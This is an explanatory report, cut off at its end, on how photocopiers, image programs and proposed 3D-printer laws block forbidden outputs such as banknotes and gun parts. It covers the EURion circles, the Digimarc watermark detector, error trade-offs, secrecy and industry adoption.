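# Machines that refuse prohibited outputs: banknote detection in copiers and gun-blocking 3D printers

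## What does it mean for a machine to refuse an output?

Some machines check what they are about to make and stop if it is forbidden. Some colour photocopiers, for example, have refused to copy banknotes since the early 1990s. 3D printers, which build objects from thin layers of plastic, may be next, because New York and California passed laws in 2026 aimed at stopping them from making gun parts. About a third of US states already ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers. Lieb (2026) points out in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that those laws apply to the people who make the guns, whereas the new ones apply to the equipment.

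A copier refuses an output when someone lays a €20 note on the glass, presses the button, and gets no usable copy. Eden (2024), in *You can't photocopy this blogpost (abusing EURion in CSS)*, suggests that readers try this on the nearest office machine. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), which advised the US Treasury on banknotes, described an early model that printed a black or blank sheet instead and could then shut down until a repairman reset it.

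A 3D printer refuses an output by not starting the print. Vice's *New Software Will Prevent You From Accidentally Printing a Gun* describes software announced by the Danish firm Create It REAL that compares a part the user submits with a database of firearm components and blocks the job if it finds a match. New York will require something similar of printers sold there from 2029 or later, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. In *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that California's main requirement cannot start until ASTM, a standards body, has acted.

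Both machines contain a gate, a step that determines whether a job may run. Much depends on where the gate is in the machine.

### From image to ink

A copier's scanner turns the sheet into a digital image, its electronics process the image, and its print engine puts the image on paper. The early banknote-refusing copier had its gate in the electronics, and the manufacturer designed the circuits so that the copier would not run with the gate disabled.

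On a home computer the route is longer. The image comes in through a scanner and its software, or as a file, and the user edits it in an image program. Software called a printer driver then translates the page into commands for a particular printer. The printer's firmware, the software built into the device, turns those commands into movements of the print head and drops of ink. A gate can be placed at any of these points. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, listed banknote detection in Adobe Photoshop, Jasc Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software.

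Different people control these points. Adobe decides what goes into Photoshop and Hewlett-Packard decides what goes into its drivers, but neither seems to have written the detection code. Murdoch tentatively traced the code to Digimarc, a company working for a group of 27 central banks, and noted that even the programmers whose products include it do not know how it works. The user controls the computer and can choose a different image program.

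The position of the check also determines which jobs it examines. The 1993 committee noticed that a colour copier's print engine could also take jobs directly from a computer, bypassing the scanner, and it could not say how much protection the banknote check would give in that case.

### From design file to plastic

A 3D print begins as a design file, often in the STL format, which describes the object's shape. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into layers and computes the toolpath, the list of machine instructions for building it, usually in G-code. The printer's firmware follows these instructions to drive the motors, the heater and the nozzle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the new laws, likens the machine to a computer-controlled hot glue gun in *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026). EFF's sample toolpath for a plain rectangular part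 is 173,490 lines long, and the typical line is just an instruction to move from one position to another while pushing out plastic.

The slicer is the natural place to recognise a shape, since it has the whole shape in memory and usually runs on an ordinary computer, but a restriction there is also easy to remove. Prusa Research, which makes printers and a slicer, told All3DP for its article *Can Your 3D Printer Refuse to Print a Gun?* that anyone can disable such a restriction in PrusaSlicer or its rival Cura, recompile the program and legally share the result, because both are open source.

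Firmware gives manufacturers more control over some printers. EFF cites updates from the printer maker Bambu that made it harder to use OrcaSlicer, an open-source slicer, until users complained and Bambu made some concessions. But many printers run open-source firmware too, and the firmware receives only a toolpath, a list of movements from which a computer could reconstruct the object's shape. EFF thinks the small computers inside many printers could not do this, so the printer would have to upload every job to a remote server. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, makes the same objection about processing power. In *Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*, however, the vendor of a product called 3D GUN'T claims that its firmware blocks unauthorised prints even when the printer is offline.

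A gate can also act after printing has begun. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (2018) divides the process into a digital stage and a physical one and considers detection before or during the print. *C3PO* (2018) proposes an image-recognition system inside the printer that would stop the job once it recognised a weapon. Such a gate would not depend on the user's choice of slicer, but it would still depend on the user leaving it in place.

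### Four kinds of gate

Gates also differ in what they check. Banknote copiers and the proposed gun-blocking printers both use a recogniser, which checks the job against a blocklist of known forbidden items and refuses anything that matches or comes close. All other jobs run. The early copier could reportedly store 32 banknote images, four for each of eight currencies, so it would presumably have copied any other note normally.

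Detection methods differ greatly in how closely an output must match a prohibited one to be refused. A strict method compares hashes, which are short codes computed from files. A printer could check the hash of each job against a table of hashes of known gun parts with little computation, but Weinberg points out that a tiny change to the file, with no effect on how the part works, produces a different hash, so the printer would no longer block the part. Software that measures similarity of shape is harder to fool in this way but needs much more computation.

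A machine with an allowlist refuses every job that is not on a list of permitted ones. Exact matching works well here, because an offender would have to make a forbidden file identical to a permitted one. The drawback is that the machine won't make a new design, even a coat hook, until somebody adds it to the list. Some of the bills that EFF describes would apply the same approach to the printers themselves. A state would keep a list of approved models, and shops could sell no others.

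With signed authorisation, each job arrives with a certificate, which is data that lets the machine verify a claim about the job. Here the certificate is an approver's digital signature. The approver computes it from the file with a secret key, and the machine checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone alters the toolpath after signing. The machine keeps no list of jobs, so it can run a new design, but only if the approver has signed it.

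EFF expects many printer makers to comply with the laws in roughly this way, by putting the recogniser in their own slicer and having the printer accept only toolpaths that the slicer has signed. The signature would show that the toolpath came from that slicer and had not been changed since. It would not provide a second check of the shape, so the toolpath for a gun part that the recogniser missed would reach the printer with a valid signature.

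The remaining kind of gate requires a proof as its certificate. The proof is a chain of reasoning showing that the job meets a specification, which is an exact statement of the conditions a job must meet to be allowed. A proof-gated device takes in the job and the proof, checks each step of the proof against the specification it holds, and acts only if every step is valid. It does not matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone has seen the design before. The device refuses any job that lacks a valid proof, even if the job is safe. For a 3D printer, it would be easy to specify that every movement of the nozzle stays inside a cube 200 mm wide, but hard to specify that the object is not part of a gun. This difficulty comes up again when proofs are discussed in detail.

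### False blocks and misses

Any of these gates can fail in two ways. It can refuse a harmless job (a false block) or let a forbidden one through (a miss).

Colour copiers give an unusually clear example of a false block. Many look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of five small circles that Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, identified on pound, mark and euro banknotes. A mailing-list message, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, reports that one copier signalled that it had detected currency when given a sheet that was blank except for the five circles. Eden put the same pattern in a web page so that copiers would refuse a harmless printout. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) reports misses in image software, which failed to recognise a banknote image after some minor manipulations.

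With a recogniser, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose a printer's gate scores every job from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to known gun parts, and refuses any that score at or above a threshold. Out of 1,000 jobs, 10 are gun parts and 990 are harmless. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Threshold | Gun parts refused | Misses | False blocks |
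|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 60 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 150 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 catches every gun part but also stops 140 more harmless jobs. If *S* is the score and *t* the threshold, the miss rate is P(*S* < *t* | forbidden) and the false-block rate is P(*S* ≥ *t* | harmless). Lowering *t* never raises the miss rate and never lowers the false-block rate.

The table also shows that when forbidden jobs are rare, most refusals can be mistakes even if the gate wrongly refuses few harmless jobs. At a threshold of 80, it wrongly refuses only about 1% of harmless jobs, but these make up 10 of its 15 refusals. At a threshold of 40, 150 of its 160 refusals are mistakes.

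Moving the threshold cannot improve both columns at once, but a score that better separates the two groups of jobs can. Central banks could arrange this because they design the notes they want machines to recognise. The 1993 committee suggested that many countries print the same trigger on their notes. The same report includes National Research Council advice that the trigger must be unique to currency, so that copiers would not shut down by accident. Nobody can add such a mark to every gun design, and some gun parts resemble harmless objects. Weinberg gives the example of the switch for a gun's safety catch, which looks much like a switch for a door. Rory Mir of EFF told Lieb that some harmless pipes might look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble an auto sear, a part that converts a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun.

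Commercial pressure also affects the threshold. The 1993 committee thought nobody would pay for an expensive copier that refused material merely resembling money. A manufacturer left to itself would therefore tend to accept more misses to avoid false blocks.

The other gates make different errors. An allowlist blocks many harmless jobs because they are new. A signature repeats any mistakes the approver made. A proof gate refuses safe jobs for which nobody has written a proof. Even with a flawless checker, it also misses any danger the specification omits.

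### Refusing, tracing and punishing

Instead of refusing a forbidden job, a machine can make its output traceable. Some advanced copiers in 1993 printed their own serial number, encoded in tiny dots, at several places on every copy. The copy came out normally, and a laboratory could later read the dots and identify the machine. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* suggests putting a unique watermark in every 3D-printed part as a simpler alternative to blocking. 3D GUN'T is meant to do both, by blocking gun parts and logging the details of each job for the authorities.

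Tracing needs no list of forbidden objects and causes no false blocks. But it marks everyone's output, including that of people who have done nothing wrong, and it does nothing until after the harm. It also identifies only the machine, which may not be enough to establish who used it in a shared office.

Punishing counterfeiters afterwards requires no change to the machine. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that the US Secret Service has a conviction rate of over 90% for counterfeiters, and suggests that publicising it might deter young people tempted to counterfeit small amounts. That figure presumably counts only people who reached court. The earlier committee judged that someone who counterfeits rarely and at random is unlikely to be caught.

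### Casual and determined offenders

That last judgement is a large part of why banks wanted copiers to refuse. In 1993 the National Research Council committee named the opportunist as the greatest threat to US currency, ahead of the professional. Its typical case was an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars and stays late to use the colour copier. Between October 1992 and June 1993 the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases of ink-jet counterfeiting, totalling 2,283 notes worth a little over $66,000. Of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, 23 consisted of a single note. Investigators have almost nothing to follow in such a case, whereas a professional leaves leads by printing in bulk, buying special supplies and involving other people.

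A casual offender is someone who uses the machine as it comes and gives up when it refuses. A determined offender will use time, money or skill to get past the gate, perhaps by altering the job, replacing the software or finding another machine. The 2007 report divides counterfeiters into five classes, from the "primitive" one who pastes new numbers onto a $10 bill to the state-sponsored one, but it uses the simpler division when it assesses banknote blocking. It concluded that the blocks undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting but are not foolproof against a determined hacker. A gate with many misses can therefore still be worth having if most of the offenders who use the machine are casual.

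But people with no particular skill or persistence can get past a block if others share a workaround. EFF argues that experienced users would be the first to work out how to disguise a gun part, and that once they published the altered files, anyone able to print a gun today could use them. Weinberg expects something similar with software, since open-source packages might include a workaround by default and people would install it without meaning to evade anything. Counting only the printer owners who could defeat the block on their own would therefore overstate its strength.

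## How do copiers and image programs recognise a banknote?

Colour copiers detect the EURion constellation, a pattern of five circles visible to anyone who knows where to look. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro detect a different signal, almost certainly a digital watermark, hidden in very slight changes to the note's artwork. Central banks put both signals on their notes for machines to find, but have never explained how the detection works. Most of what outsiders know comes from patents, a contract with its key passages blacked out, and a few researchers who tested which images the machines refused.

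### The five circles

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found the circles while experimenting with a colour copier that refused banknotes. He described them on a single page dated 8 February 2002. The name EURion combines EUR, the currency code for the euro, with Orion, the constellation the pattern resembles.

Each circle is about 1 mm across. Four circles surround a fifth near the middle, and this group repeats at different angles over parts of the note. Designers work the circles into the picture. According to a news report quoted in *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, the circles appear among the musical notes on the £20 note, the stars on the euro and the zeros in the background of the $20 bill. Some countries, including China and India, use a second arrangement, a pentagon with no circle in the middle.

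The circles are usually yellow, and sometimes green or orange. Kuhn noted that they show up particularly well in the blue channel. A scanner records each point of a page as three numbers, for the red, green and blue light it reflects. White paper reflects all three, but yellow ink absorbs blue, so a yellow circle is dark in the blue channel and nearly as bright as the paper in the other two. People easily overlook pale yellow circles on white paper because blue light contributes little to how bright something looks to them.

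Kuhn suggested that a program could find the circles with a matched filter. This is a small template of the thing sought, here a circle 1 mm wide, which the program slides over the image. At each position it multiplies every value in the template by the pixel underneath and adds up the results:

R(x, y) = Σ T(u, v) · B(x + u, y + v)

*T* is the template, *B* is the blue channel and the sum runs over all points (*u*, *v*) of the template. *R* peaks wherever the image contains a circle of the right size. The program must then check whether five of the peaks form the constellation. It can do this by comparing the ten distances between them with stored values, since those distances stay the same when the note is turned on the glass.

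Kuhn offered the filter as an easy method and did not show that copiers use it. The blank-sheet test that Richard Clayton reported shows only that the circles are enough to trigger one copier, though Murdoch treats them as the confirmed basis of detection in colour copiers. Clayton also passed on a suggestion that the combination of groups on a note identifies the bank that issued it, but he had no firm results on that.

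### The Omron patent

Clayton had heard that Omron, a Japanese electronics company, invented the pattern, but in 2004 he called this hearsay. The best evidence for it is a US patent application that five Omron inventors filed on 20 January 1995, after three Japanese applications in 1994. The patent, *Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues, 1998), describes a copier that refuses any document carrying a certain pattern of small marks. In August 2005 the Reserve Bank of India listed an "Omron anti-photocopying feature" on a new 50-rupee note, which gives the claim some support. The patent's closest example has ten marks around a central one, whereas the EURion constellation has four. The patent therefore covers a family of patterns, and the constellation seems to belong to it.

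The inventors wanted to replace a slower kind of recogniser, which scanned the original four times. On the first scan, it treated the sheet as a banknote and looked for the rough position of the paper watermark. On the second, it found the note's edges and two corners and used them to calculate its exact position and angle. It then calculated where a red seal should be, and checked for the seal on the third scan. If the seal was there, it blacked out the copy on the fourth.

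This method did not work in a copier that scanned only once. It also needed so much memory for each kind of note that it could recognise only a few kinds, and somebody had to choose and store a new set of features whenever a bank issued a new design. The early copier with room for 32 banknote images had a similar limit.

Katoh and colleagues therefore set out to build an inexpensive detector that would need only one scan, keep up with the copier and use little memory. They wanted it to miss almost no banknotes and very rarely refuse an ordinary document. It also had to work on future notes. They proposed that banks print one agreed pattern somewhere on every note, so that the copier would need to detect only that pattern.

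Detection takes four steps:

1. The scanner supplies a full-colour image at 400 dots per inch. The detector averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels into one large pixel, then turns the result into plain black and white. Fine detail and small printing errors disappear. At this resolution a circle 1 mm wide is about 16 pixels across, or four of the large ones.
2. A small window moves over the coarse image and picks out places that might be a corner or the centre of the pattern. This is quick, but it also turns up a lot of places that are nothing of the kind.
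3. For each candidate, the detector goes back to the detailed image and finds the exact position of the corner or centre. It drops the candidate if, for example, the supposed circle has no consistent centre. Otherwise it cuts out the surrounding region.
4. It compares that region with the stored pattern and calculates a score for how well they fit. If the score exceeds a threshold, the copier stops or prints solid black.

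The scoring uses fuzzy logic, in which a feature can be partly present. In one example, the detector divides the region into four parts and counts 24, 26, 30 and 29 dark pixels in them. Its stored rules turn these counts into a fit of 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so it accepts the region as a match. The detector does this while the copier's ordinary circuits prepare the same image for printing, so a user copying a letter would not have to wait.

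The version that most resembles the EURion constellation works by counting. The detector first finds every small mark of the right shape and size on the page and records where it is. It then takes each mark in turn as a possible centre and places a grid of 15 × 15 cells around it. Cells on the outline where the other marks should lie have a weight of 1. Cells one step away from the outline have a weight of 0.8, cells two steps away have 0.5, and the rest have 0. If the number of marks in the weighted cells is close enough to the expected ten, the fit is the average of their weights:

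fit = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Ten marks exactly on the outline give a fit of 1. If a misprint shifts all ten by one cell, the fit is 0.8. If one mark has worn away and the other nine are in place, the average fit is still 1 and the detector still recognises the note.

Counting the marks ignores their positions on the outline, so a different arrangement of ten marks could pass. Katoh and colleagues therefore add a further check. When the count gives a good fit, the device cuts out the region and compares it with the stored pattern at one angle after another. This comparison is slow, but the device runs it on only a few regions.

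One circuit in the patent also checks colour. It sets an upper and a lower limit for each of red, green and blue, and lets a pixel through only if all three values are within their limits. This is meant to tell real marks from dummy marks in another colour. It is unknown whether copiers on the market check the colour of the circles this strictly.

The inventors claim in the patent that the chance of an ordinary document containing the pattern is practically nil. This is plausible, since they could choose a pattern that ordinary documents do not contain. For extra safety, they suggest putting several different patterns on a note and refusing a page only if enough of them appear. They also suggest that a pattern could encode the denomination, letting the copier record what somebody had tried to copy. Nobody outside the industry seems to know whether any copier does this.

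### The detector in Photoshop

Image programs got their banknote detector a few years later. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial countries, authorised work on a system to deter people from counterfeiting money with personal computers. They announced the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) in the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) reports that the public had learned of it two months earlier, in January 2004, when it was already in Photoshop CS and Paint Shop Pro 8. A user who opened a picture of a banknote saw an error message with a link to a website run by the central banks.

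Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, concluded from tests in 2004 that Kuhn's circles were neither necessary nor sufficient for the software to recognise a banknote, and probably played no part in detection. He automatically generated altered images of banknotes and recorded which ones the software refused. It accepted a piece of a £10 note that contained every EURion constellation he knew of on the note. When he extended the piece by a single column of pixels, the software identified it as currency, and it still did so after he blanked out all the circles. Both programs also recognised a piece of the new $20 bill that contained no constellation.

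Another possibility was that the software checked the histogram, a count of how many pixels an image has of each colour. Some people believed that certain printers recognised money this way, since a banknote has an unusual mixture of inks. The $20 piece was a borderline case, and small changes to it changed the result, but they also altered the mixture of colours, so they did not rule out a histogram. Murdoch therefore made a tiled version of the piece with exactly the same histogram. A detector that used only the histogram would have treated both images alike. The software refused the original and accepted the tiled version, so it must have been responding to how the colours were arranged. The test covered Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, so it does not show how the printers recognised money.

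Murdoch also mapped which parts of a note the software reacted to. He chose starting points 500 pixels apart on a scan of a £20 note, 3,524 pixels wide and 1,906 high, and from each looked for the smallest square that the software would still identify as currency, to within 5 pixels. The three smallest measured 319, 320 and 362 pixels on a side. Two were at the left edge and one was towards the right. A 320-pixel square covers about 1.5% of the scan, so the full signal that the software uses must fit within a small part of the note and be repeated in several places. Other starting points needed much larger squares. Murdoch and Laurie add that the software responded most strongly to areas of very fine lines at varying angles. Banknote printers had long used such lines to spoil copies, because a low-resolution scanner turns them into visible ripples.

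The programs opened ordinary photographs at once and showed the error message for unaltered banknotes after a short time. Borderline images took a few seconds longer, whether they were accepted or refused. Murdoch infers from these timings that the software runs a series of tests, with the quick ones first, and keeps a running score. The program would refuse the image if the score rose above an upper limit and open it if the score fell below a lower limit. It would run a slower and presumably more accurate test only if the score lay between the two. This is a sensible design, and the Omron patent saves time in much the same way.

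Rival companies make Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro, but both programs switched between accepting and rejecting on exactly the same borderline images. Murdoch took this as a sign that they contained the same code. He examined the program files and found the letters DMRC, the stock-market symbol of Digimarc, a specialist in digital watermarks. News reports later confirmed that Digimarc had written the detector.

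Digimarc's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission also confirm this. Its *Counterfeit Deterrence System Development and License Agreement* is a contract with the Bank for International Settlements, which acts for the central banks. It describes the CDS as an improvement on a copyright-protection system Digimarc already had. The copy Digimarc filed in 1999 withheld even the client's name. The 1999 date means the company was already under contract before the governors gave their authorisation in May 2000, perhaps for the early phases of the work.

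### How software can find a watermark

Digimarc has not published the method used in the CDS, but the general principle of watermark detection is well known. Suppose a bank has a secret pattern *w* that gives each of *N* pixels a value of +1 or −1, apparently at random. The bank makes the picture very slightly brighter, by an amount *a*, wherever the pattern is +1, and darker by the same amount wherever it is −1. Nobody looking at the picture will notice. The detector, which also has the pattern, multiplies every pixel of the image by the matching value of *w* and takes the average:

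c = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ + a·wᵢ)·wᵢ = (1/N) Σ hᵢ·wᵢ + a

Here *h* is the brightness of the original picture, measured from its average. The second form follows because *w* times itself is always 1. The picture is unrelated to the secret pattern, so the products *hᵢ·wᵢ* are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel out. Their average is typically about σ/√*N* in size, where σ is the standard deviation of the picture's brightness. The result is therefore close to 0 for an image without the watermark and close to *a* for an image with it.

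An example with invented figures shows how well this can work. A square of 320 × 320 pixels, about the size of Murdoch's smallest pieces, gives an *N* of 102,400. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 with a standard deviation of 50, and the watermark changes each pixel by one level, the leftover from the picture is about 50/320, or 0.16. The watermark contributes 1, more than six times as much. A detector that has the watermark's pattern can therefore find a change far too faint to see, by combining the evidence from about a hundred thousand pixels.

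At a threshold of 0.5, halfway between the two expected results, the detector would wrongly refuse about one unmarked image in 1,500 and miss about the same share of marked ones. That is a high error rate for a program in which people open millions of ordinary photographs. With a threshold of 0.8, it would wrongly refuse fewer than one unmarked image in six million, but it would miss one marked piece in ten.

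The makers of the CDS seem to have faced this choice and preferred missing some banknotes to blocking harmless images. Murdoch could not produce any false blocks, and judged that the designers had tuned the software to let doubtful images through. Adobe said it had turned down earlier versions because they blocked too many harmless images. As with the copiers of 1993, the company selling the product insisted on few false blocks.

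A real banknote complicates the calculation, partly because a printing press lays down lines of ink and does not set the brightness of separate pixels. *Methods and devices for recognizing banknotes and responding accordingly* (Rhoads, 2002), a Digimarc patent, proposes slight changes to the note's line art. A slightly thicker line puts more ink in one spot, making it a little darker. This would fit with Murdoch and Laurie's finding that areas of fine lines triggered the software most strongly.

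The detector also does not know how the note lies in the image. If the note is at an angle, or larger or smaller than life, the secret pattern no longer lines up with the pixels. In *Digital watermarks and methods for security documents*, Rhoads (2002) adds a calibration pattern to the document to help the detector read the hidden data even if the scan is rotated or rescaled.

Murdoch and Laurie saw signs that the CDS deals with the same problem. They ran the software on different images under a debugger, a tool that shows a program's inner steps, and compared its behaviour. It split each image into segments, sharpened them and applied a frequency transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves of various spacings and directions. Shifting the picture doesn't change the strengths of these waves. Rotating the picture rotates a chart of the strengths by the same angle, and enlarging the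 picture shrinks the chart. The software also converted between ordinary and log-polar coordinates, which give each point's position as an angle and the logarithm of its distance from the centre. In log-polar form, a rotation by 10 degrees shifts the chart 10 degrees along the angle axis, and an enlargement by a factor *s* shifts it by log *s* along the other. A detector can search for these shifts much more easily than it can try every combination of angle and size.

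In another step, the software compared each pixel with the average of its neighbours. This would remove much of the visible picture and leave the small local differences where a watermark would be. It would thus reduce σ in the formula above and make the two groups of images easier to tell apart.

A watermark detector would be expected to use all these steps, though other image-matching methods use some of them too. The plainest public statement comes from the trade publication Currency News, which wrote in December 2022 that Digimarc's watermark, embedded in the note's artwork, is central to the CDS.

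### A target marked by its issuer

The circles and the watermark both work because central banks design the notes they want machines to refuse. The banks can put a known signal in a note, so a machine only has to detect that signal, not recognise each note's design. Copiers do not need an update when a bank prints the signal on a new note, so a machine built in 2000 can refuse a note designed in 2015. The central banks say they chose the CDS because it was easy to add to banknotes, would work on the notes of many countries and could be installed widely.

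An issuer can also make its banknotes easier to detect. The contract between Digimarc and the Bank for International Settlements provides for a "Verification Test" to check whether something, presumably the watermark, is "Properly Embedded". With such a test, a bank could find out before printing that a design was hard to detect, and change it.

The detector reacts to the mark regardless of what the image is for. Murdoch and Laurie point out that copying a banknote is legal in some circumstances, and they asked how the system would handle these exceptions. A detector of this kind can't handle them by itself, because an illustration for a museum catalogue contains the same mark as the first stage of a forgery. It also can't detect banknotes that lack the mark. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the group of banks behind the CDS, promised only that the system would stop computers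 from capturing or reproducing "a protected banknote".

Because the circles are visible, anyone can draw them on a page that has nothing to do with money, as Eden did with a web page. Some cheque issuers print them too, which is close to what the Omron inventors intended, since their pattern was also for share certificates and other securities. A hidden watermark is harder to misuse this way, because a person must know what it is before adding it to something else. That may be one reason Murdoch found no false blocks in the software.

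### What secrecy bought and what it cost

The designers of both systems tried to keep users from learning what the machines detected. Katoh and colleagues stated this as one of their aims. They wanted the marks to be small, and suggested scattering similar dummy marks among them so that an "uninformed person" could not tell which ones counted. *Apparatus and method for image processing and print system for preventing forgery*, a patent, describes a printer that continues for an irregular length of time after detecting the pattern, so that the point where the ink ends does not reveal the pattern's position on the note.

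Secrecy protected the circles for several years. They appeared on notes from about 1996, and Kuhn, a researcher who worked them out using a copier, published his page in 2002. The secret was never well kept, though, because a company must publish its invention to get a patent, and anyone could read Omron's from December 1998.

The details of the CDS have stayed secret much longer. People noticed the software within months of its release, and Murdoch and Laurie had worked out its broad stages by the end of 2004, but no one has published a full description of the algorithm or the watermark. Hiding the signal in the artwork seems to have protected it better than hiding circles among other circles.

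It's less clear how much the secrecy matters for the banks' purpose. An office worker who gives up when the copier refuses would also give up if the method were public. Secrecy makes a difference with people who are prepared to study the machine, and the banks never expected to stop all of them. Similarly, Murdoch and Laurie say that publishing the source code would let counterfeiters remove the detector, but that this might not be a problem if the aim is only to prevent casual counterfeiting. They also report that document security specialists disagree about secrecy in general but still guard machine-reading methods closely.

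The secrecy of the detector's source code largely burdened people who had nothing to do with counterfeiting. Adobe counted the harmless images that the detector refused, but could not find out why it refused them because it had no access to the code. The central banks planned to assure users that the CDS would not track what they did on their computers, but users had no way to check. Free software could not include the detector at all, because programs under the GNU General Public License, a common licence for such software, must come with their source code. The central banks protected themselves with a contract that requires Digimarc to deposit the technical information, including source code, with an independent custodian.

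Because of the secrecy, nobody has published error rates for either system. Murdoch's tests are the best outside evidence on the CDS, and they cover a few notes and two programs from a single year. There is no public information on how the watermark is encoded, which notes carry it, or whether Photoshop still contains the version he tested. Nobody has published the limits of size, colour and spacing that copiers accept for the circles, the reason for the second arrangement, or an answer to Clayton's question about whether the groups identify the bank. The version of the contract that names the Bank for International Settlements became public in 2008, but it is little help. It defines the CDS as "a system for", followed by a blank, then "that includes, without limitation", followed by another blank. Its definition of a digital watermark is also mostly blank, except for a few phrases about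 slight or imperceptible changes to a printed document.

Little has been published since 2004. In a 2006 poster, Murdoch still described the software's workings as not publicly known. *Recognizing Banknote Patterns for Protecting Economic Transactions*, a 2010 poster, covers recognition of the EURion constellation, which was already public, and adds nothing about the watermark. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a group of 35 central banks and note-printing authorities that "supports and deploys" technologies against digital counterfeiting, but do not name the signal those technologies detect. The system is evidently still in use, because Digimarc (2022) announced that the central banks had extended its contract by five years, to the end of 2029.

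## How widely was banknote detection adopted, and did it reduce counterfeiting?

Central banks persuaded many makers of copiers, printers, scanners and image programs to install banknote detection, apparently without any law requiring it. Experts who advised the US Treasury believed the technology deterred casual counterfeiters, but no published study seems to have separated its effect on counterfeiting from the effects of new banknote designs, policing and other changes in the same years.

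### From one copier to free software

Officials worried about colour copiers first. From 1983 the Federal Reserve Board and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints US banknotes, sponsored a series of studies of them. According to the National Research Council, all the studies pointed out that capable machines were becoming cheaper and more widely available. In 1985 the council itself warned that police might be unable to cope with so many potential counterfeiters and that people might lose confidence in the dollar. The G10 central banks set up a study group on "modern reproduction technologies" in the early 1990s, and Currency News traces the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group back to it.

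In 1993 the National Research Council knew of only one manufacturer whose copiers refused banknotes. Its committee could not tell whether that company would let competitors use the technology. It also feared that the extra electronics would make the cheapest copiers and printers too expensive to sell.

The central banks later avoided both problems by paying for detection software themselves and giving it away. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) quotes Federal Reserve spokeswoman Susan Stawick as saying the code was free to the digital-imaging industry. The Federal Reserve allocated $2.9 million to research on deterring counterfeiting in fiscal 2003, though this may have covered work other than the software. A G10 working party was asking hardware and software companies to accept the software even before it was ready, according to Fraud Intelligence's *Making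 money*.

A company that adopted the software only had to pass each image to the detector and show a message if the detector found a banknote. Murdoch reported that Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, described adoption as optional. The central banks also say that manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily.

Outsiders do not know how many companies adopted banknote detection. Stawick declined to give a number, citing confidentiality agreements. Besides the products that Murdoch listed, CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* mentions a graphics program by Ulead Systems that also blocked currency. Microsoft said that it had not built the technology into Windows, so users could still open an image of a banknote in any program that lacked its own detector.

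Banknote detection was evidently widespread by 2007. The National Research Council wrote that commercial colour printers refused to print major currencies "by international agreement", and that scanners and image software contained similar technology. It did not identify the agreement, but probably meant the arrangement between central banks and manufacturers, since the banks have always described adoption as voluntary.

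The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group has also grown, from 27 member central banks in 2004 to 36 on its current membership page, *About CBCDG*. That list includes Croatia and South Africa, but the one in the group's *Frequently Asked Questions* does not. Neither list includes China or India, which print a version of the circles on their notes.

### The discovery in Photoshop

Adobe released Photoshop CS, the first version with the banknote detector, in the autumn of 2003. It did not tell customers about the detector because the central banks had asked it not to. One customer complained in an Adobe support forum that the $649 program behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill. By early January 2004, the press had reported the story.

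Adobe and the banks had expected the reaction. On 7 January, Adobe's Kevin Connor emailed the Bank of Canada to say that the "online outcry" had finally begun, a little later than he had expected. The communications kit the banks had given Adobe was mainly for press enquiries and telephone calls, so Connor drafted his own statement for the forum and asked the Bank of Canada to approve it. Eugenie Foster of the Federal Reserve forwarded his email to US officials in *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004) and told her colleagues that events were unfolding much as the group had anticipated.

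Many of the complaints were about censorship and whether Adobe would next block copyrighted or adult images. Connor denied any such plan. The worry about copyright had some technical basis, since a watermark detector can be made to refuse any picture whose owner has added the right watermark, and Digimarc had developed the banknote system from one for protecting copyright. Adult images in general carry no common mark, so such a detector could not recognise them.

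Security experts disagreed about whether Adobe had behaved well. Bruce Schneier called the system great because it stopped the casual counterfeiter and did not affect privacy. Gene Spafford of Purdue University thought Adobe should have prominently told its customers about the system. He also wondered how closely the company had been able to examine software it had not written.

Keeping the detector secret may have weakened it as a deterrent. In 1993 the National Research Council committee expected the copier's block to discourage people partly because they would know about it. A detector can't discourage someone who has never heard of it from trying, though its refusal may still end the attempt. The publicity of January 2004 may therefore have helped the central banks, though it also prompted people to look for workarounds. A Wired article, excerpted in a reader comment on Princeton CITP's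 *Photoshop and Currency*, reported that users began finding them almost as soon as they heard of the system.

### Lawful users and official images

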